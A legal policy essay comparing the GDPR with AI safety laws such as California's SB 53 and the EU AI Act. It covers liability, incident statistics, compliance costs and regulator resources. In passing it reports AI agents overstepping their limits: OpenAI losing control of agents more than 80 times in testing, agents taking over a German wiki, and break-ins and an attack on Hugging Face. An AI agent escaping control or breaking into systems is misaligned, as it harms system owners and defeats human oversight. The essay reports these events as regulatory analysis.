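American courts can treat the breach of a statute as evidence of negligence. In California, a court presumes a company was negligent if it broke a statute and the breach injured someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way the statute was meant to prevent. A breach of SB 53 would probably not create that presumption for a teenager's family, because legislators wrote it to prevent catastrophes. COPPA would not have helped in *Raine* or the Habib case either, since both boys were over 12.

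Documents that a company writes to comply with a safety law are likely to be more useful. A published safety framework can show which dangers the developer knew about and what precautions it considered necessary. Florida already uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this way, alleging that the company promised extensive evaluation of high-risk systems but tested GPT-4o, the model that Raine used, for only a week so that it could launch before a Google product. IBTimes UK reports that California likewise relies on OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If these documents are used against developers, they could write vaguer frameworks and admit less, but mandatory reporting with penalties for false statements limits that temptation.

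Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the presumption of a defect requires the breach of a product safety requirement. The GDPR's rules are unlikely to count as product safety requirements, but parts of the AI Act may. The closest fit for the teenager's case is the Act's ban on systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a seriously harmful way. Its duties on systemic risk fit less well because they address large-scale harm. Claimants may also be able to sue under national law. Section 823(2) of Germany's Civil Code requires anyone who breaks a law intended to protect others to compensate them, so a court would have to decide whether the rule was meant to prevent this kind of injury.

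Data protection law can also help claimants obtain evidence. A user who survives can request a copy of his conversations under Article 15 of the GDPR before he sues. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. A data protection authority's finding that a chatbot lacked age checks, such as Italy's against Replika, also gives a family a good starting point for proving that the company was careless.

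### Whether liability can deter a catastrophe

Liability law may also prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies this argument to the most extreme risks in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that developers now impose risks on outsiders without bearing the full cost, and that courts should hold them strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous systems.

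One objection to relying on liability is that no developer could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 100,000 risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $10 million on prevention, while society would want it to spend up to $1 billion. The company would pay nothing if the disaster also destroyed the courts.

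Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller harm. A court would order the developer to compensate the victims and pay punitive damages for the much larger risk it had taken. If the company in the example had a 1 in 10 chance of causing such an incident, the court would add $10 billion in punitive damages, making the expected cost $1 billion, equal to the expected harm. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the developers' safety measures.

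The attack on Hugging Face is close to the kind of incident Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but revealed a more serious danger. It also shows how hard his proposal would be to apply. A court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the punitive damages ten times too high. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and that they may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. If the victim lost $10 million, punitive damages of $10 billion would be a thousand times the compensation. The proposal would therefore need legislation and might still be unconstitutional. It would also have no effect if the catastrophe came without a smaller incident first.

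The objection is much weaker for smaller catastrophes. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in property damage, which is 0.1% of the value of the company in the example. A developer of that size could pay such a claim, so ordinary liability already gives it a reason to be careful, if victims can prove that its model caused the damage.

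## Measuring how much of the burden each law carries

The lawsuits show where injured people turn when neither the GDPR nor a safety law helps them, but not how often that happens. "Burden" can mean the share of harms a law covers, the work it requires of companies, the staff and money devoted to it, or the conduct it has changed. Data protection law scores higher on most of these measures, largely because it is older and applies to almost every organisation. None of these measures is a good guide to the catastrophes the safety laws were written to prevent.

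### What share of incidents each law covers

The best-known public record of AI harms is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection built mainly from news reports. It covers every kind of AI, including self-driving cars and facial recognition. Its editors group all the reports of one event into a numbered incident, and the numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, used software to sort an earlier set of 988 incidents into MIT's seven domains of risk. This table shows the resulting counts, which the database publishes, and the last column adds the laws most likely to matter in the EU.

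| Domain | Incidents | Share | Laws most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% | Criminal law; the GDPR if someone misuses a person's face, voice or details |
| Safety failures and limitations | 261 | 26% | Product safety and liability law |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 219 | 22% | Equality law, the GDPR, the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% | The GDPR if the falsehood is about an identifiable person |
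| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% | The GDPR |
| Human-computer interaction, and social and economic harm | 40 | 4% | Liability and consumer law |

The 8% for privacy and security underestimates what data protection law covers. ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would probably count as misinformation, and a scam video that uses a doctor's face would count as misuse, although both involve personal data. The database's narrower categories include 193 cases of fraud and manipulation, 115 of unfair discrimination and 105 of false information. Together with the privacy cases, these make up 489 incidents, just under half of the total. The GDPR would have applied to all of them if each had concerned an identifiable person and happened in the EU.

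That count is generous, and a law that applies may not help. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. A data protection authority cannot fine a scammer it is unable to locate or the maker of an unidentified tool.

Few of the incidents involve large-scale danger. Of the 283 misuse cases, 277 involved fraud or influence campaigns, and six involved cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Of the 261 safety failures, 253 were systems that did not work reliably, and eight were everything else in that domain, including dangerous capabilities and models pursuing their own goals. The six misuse cases and eight safety failures make up 1.4% of all incidents.

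More recent entries look similar. Among the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 27 scams, 12 cases of sexual images, 12 involving privacy, identity or reputation, 11 of chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or similar risks, and 11 involving agents or cybersecurity. But Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating these counts as a measure of how often each harm occurs. For example, he had searched for older cases in Kosovo, which raised the number of political fakes. Several agent incidents from late July also missed the cutoff.

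MIT's newer tracker tries to link incidents directly to the AI Act. MIT reports that its software puts 5% of them in the Act's "unacceptable" class and 26% in its "high risk" class. Those classes come from the Act's rules on particular uses and are unrelated to systemic risk. The labels are also unreliable. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two human reviewers classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the Act's risk levels scored 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Four of the eight language models tested agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict less than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model matched the human level of agreement, but it was tested on the same ten incidents that had guided the rewriting. The models were much better at choosing a domain, so the table above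 is more trustworthy than the 5% and 26% figures.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another monitor based on news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of total coverage, so privacy's share can fall when journalists write more about deepfakes, even if people's privacy is no safer.

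### What incident counts miss

If a disaster that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, yet there is a 99% chance that a ten-year record won't include it. The record would look much the same if the chance were one in a million. Incident counts therefore cannot show whether the risk of catastrophe is small or large. The case for safety regulation has to rest on tests of what models can do and on warnings such as the break-ins of July 2026.

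Incident counts also understate the harm that data protection law was designed to address. If a company trained a model on ten million people's private messages, that would count as one incident, or as none if no journalist found out. Mylius told Booth that privacy problems and the erosion of rights are "less obvious when an individual incident happens" but add up to significant harm.

Official reports will not fill these gaps soon. As Booth points out, the AI Act and SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious cases.

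### What the laws cost companies

The GDPR applies to far more organisations than AI safety regulation does. In France alone, 109,249 organisations have appointed a data protection officer to oversee compliance, according to the French data protection authority (CNIL, 2026). The European Commission wrote to a few dozen developers when it first used its powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026.

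*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, provides the best estimate of what the GDPR costs. It compares European and American customers of a large cloud provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less computing. The team calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data. Not all of the reduction is waste, because the GDPR is partly meant to make firms store less data. The data also predate the boom in language models.

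In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's value. These were forecasts by the institution proposing the law. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models later, so the figures do not include the cost of testing a large model for systemic risk.

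Across the economy, the GDPR surely costs more than the rules on systemic risk, because far more organisations have to comply with it. For one of the largest developers, the rules on systemic risk could cost more, although it would probably do some of the required testing and security work without a law.

### Staff and money

The figures for the AI Office come from Soares and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Those for Ireland come from the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* and The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). The UK figures come from the accounts of the ICO, which became the Information Commission.

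| Authority | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 145 in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety | €46.5 million in funding, possibly for more than one year |
| Ireland: Data Protection Commission | 295 in June 2026 | €29.4 million a year in 2025 |
| France: CNIL | 303 posts in 2025 | €30.2 million in 2025 |
| UK: Information Commission | Staff costs of £79.6 million | £111.9 million in income, year to March 2026 |
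| California | No separate agency | No separate budget |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Law takes effect in January 2027 |

The two American states are hard to compare with Europe. In California, the Attorney General enforces SB 53 along with the rest of the state's law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, also prepares for fires and earthquakes.

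In Europe, data protection authorities have more people, but they have to deal with every employer, hospital and online shop as well as AI developers. Ireland's regulator expects about 20,000 complaints in 2026, and people increasingly use AI to write them. A quarter of its staff, or about 74 people, handle complaints directly, so each would handle about 270 a year. The French authority received 20,150 complaints in 2025. It set up an AI department in early 2023, but most of its 303 posts are for other work.

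Ireland's regulator told its government that the Commission had 270 people and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone. The regulator was seeking a larger budget and had reason to choose a comparison that made its own resources look small, but the contrast is still striking for an authority that supervises many of the world's largest technology companies. It asked for an extra €10 million for 2026, and the government promised €3 million.

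The AI Office's two most relevant teams have 72 people in total, or roughly two for each developer that received the Commission's questions. By that measure, the Office is much better staffed than France's authority, which has one post for every 361 organisations with a data protection officer. But two people are few to oversee a company with thousands of engineers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

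Expertise matters as well as numbers. In 2022 and 2023, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 representatives of data protection authorities in all 27 member states. It found that many authorities struggled to regulate new technologies. ChatGPT was released partway through the interviews, so the finding may be out of date, but language models are unlikely to have made the authorities' work easier.

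### What companies have changed

So far there is more evidence that data protection authorities have changed how developers behave than that AI safety regulators have. Italy's 2023 order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT, and companies delayed or cancelled nine AI launches after Ireland's regulator intervened. The Irish figure comes from the regulator, and nobody can know what the companies would have done without the intervention.

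*Another Path for AI Regulation* (Le Bonniec, 2024) argues that the GDPR, as the authorities interpret it, remains crucial to how companies build AI systems in the EU, even with the AI Act in place. The French authority's guidance, for instance, extends to the workers who label training data, often in other countries, because labelling a person's photograph or conversation also counts as processing personal data. Le Bonniec wrote before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so he could not compare their effects with those of the GDPR.

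The influence of the safety laws is harder to isolate. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required one, so SB 53 does not explain why these documents exist. Under SB 53, however, a large developer now risks a penalty if it quietly ignores its own framework. The AI Act probably explains why OpenAI filed a report on its agents' takeover of the German wiki.

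### Whether data protection authorities are the real AI regulators

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, observed in *How Data Protection Authorities are De Facto Regulating Generative AI* (2023) that data protection authorities were already acting against chatbots while legislators were still debating AI laws. Ruschemeier drew the same conclusion from investigations in Italy, Poland and elsewhere, writing that "data protection authorities are already AI regulators".

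This accurately describes what happened between 2023 and 2025. The best reply is that the authorities regulate only one aspect of AI. They can order a company to check its users' ages or delete a dataset, but they have no mandate to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Office has also had its own powers since August 2026. Ruschemeier herself doubts that the GDPR suits the technology. The law assumes that someone can identify each piece of data and each step in its processing, and people can then manage their own information. Nobody can do that for text scraped from much of the internet.

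The AI Act gives data protection authorities a larger role. Le Bonniec notes that under Article 74(8) they also supervise high-risk AI in law enforcement, border control and justice, and that the EDPB has asked member states to extend this role to other high-risk systems. If states agree, the same authorities will increasingly enforce both laws with much the same staff.

In *The law of everything* (2018), Nadezhda Purtova, a law professor at Utrecht University, had predicted a different problem: if everything is personal data, the GDPR's demanding duties will apply to everything, and companies will not be able to comply with them or authorities to enforce them. She argued that almost any information can become personal data once someone uses it to assess or influence people, and gave the example of a Dutch street where a project collected data, including weather data, to predict and prevent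 aggressive behaviour. She suggested looking for remedies for harm caused by information without first asking whether the information is personal.

Defenders of the GDPR can answer that courts can narrow the concept of personal data, as the CJEU did for some recipients of pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB*. They can add that many of the duties grow with the risk, so a firm that records rainfall does not need the safeguards of a chatbot maker. This answer is weaker for language models, because their training data is full of names. The ban on processing special category data is also no less strict when the risk is low.

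Purtova seems right about enforcement, given how many complaints each official has to handle. But under her alternative, someone would have to decide which harms count, and a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer might have to prove how the story harmed him. The GDPR does not require that proof for a correction.

### Harms that no individual can claim for

Another criticism is that individual rights don't address harm to society. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, distinguishes in *Beyond the individual* (2021) between harm to a person, to a group and to society. An AI system can damage elections or the rule of law without injuring any one voter enough for a lawsuit. Smuha suggests borrowing from environmental law, which gives the public access to information and lets people challenge a decision without proving that it injured them personally.

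Salomé Viljoen, an American law professor, argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that companies value one person's data largely because it lets them draw conclusions about other people. If a model learns from thousands of willing patients how depressed people write, an employer could use it to guess that a job applicant is depressed. The patients' consent does not protect the applicant, and she could not have prevented the training by withholding her own data. Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are acceptable.

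The GDPR is less individualistic than these arguments suggest. Authorities can open inquiries without a complaint, companies have to assess risks in advance, and non-profits can bring cases for many people at once. The applicant would also have rights once the employer processed a guess about her health. The AI Act goes further by including harm to "society as a whole" in its definition of systemic risk.

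This reply is only partly convincing, because each law covers societal harm only under certain conditions. A data protection authority can act only when personal data is involved, and the rules on systemic risk apply only to dangers specific to the most advanced models. If cheap, older models filled a country's news sites with invented stories about no one in particular, neither condition would be met. Smuha's proposals would help, but only if a public body had the money to use them.

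### Whether data protection only slows AI down

Some critics think that data protection law delays useful models without making them safer. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blames the way authorities apply the GDPR more than the law itself. She counts up to 46 different views, from 27 member states, 16 German states, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. When DeepSeek's chatbot arrived, Italy's authority moved to ban it, while France's and Spain's opened investigations. She also notes that the UK has nearly the same law but let Meta go ahead with training on public posts in September 2024. Meta did not start in the EU until the end of May 2025.

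There is good evidence that the GDPR has suppressed some products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on misusing people's data, but probably not all of them did.

Arnal's comparison is weaker than it first appears. As she acknowledges, the British regulator did not approve Meta's plan, so Meta gained time but not legal certainty. In the EU, the delay led to clearer notices and more filtering of the data. The authorities may also disagree less than they used to. They reached 572 final decisions in cross-border procedures in 2025, and for the second year running the EDPB did not have to issue a binding decision to settle a dispute, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025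 Annual Report*. Even if they do disagree less, a company still can't know in advance what they will decide, and Arnal's proposal for a stronger EDPB would help with that.

The critics are right about the gravest safety dangers, since removing phone numbers from training data does not stop an agent from breaking into a server. But it does protect the people whose numbers are removed, and an age check can keep a child away from a chatbot that was never meant for children. Whether these protections are worth an eight-month delay depends on how much the model would have helped people in the meantime, which neither side has measured.

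### Countries without a safety statute

The UK has no statute like SB 53 and no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, so data protection law carries more of the burden there. The country has considerable expertise in AI safety. Transformer reports that its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, began with £100 million, more than twice the funding of the EU's AI Office. It also reports that the institute had hired at least two of that office's staff by August 2025. But the institute tests models by agreement with the developers and cannot fine them or order them to withdraw a product.

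The Information Commission can impose fines and issue orders, which helps explain why it was the body that obtained commitments from the largest providers of generative AI. According to the ICO, it also works with the competition, financial and communications regulators through a joint forum. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can act against some harmful content under online safety law, and opened an investigation after users of Grok made sexual images of real people. In Canada too, it was privacy commissioners who investigated ChatGPT and Grok.

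These powers do not cover the most dangerous capabilities. A developer that operated only in the UK would have to tell the Information Commission within 72 hours if it leaked its users' names and put those users at risk, but no AI statute would require it to tell anyone if it discovered that its model could help someone make a pathogen.
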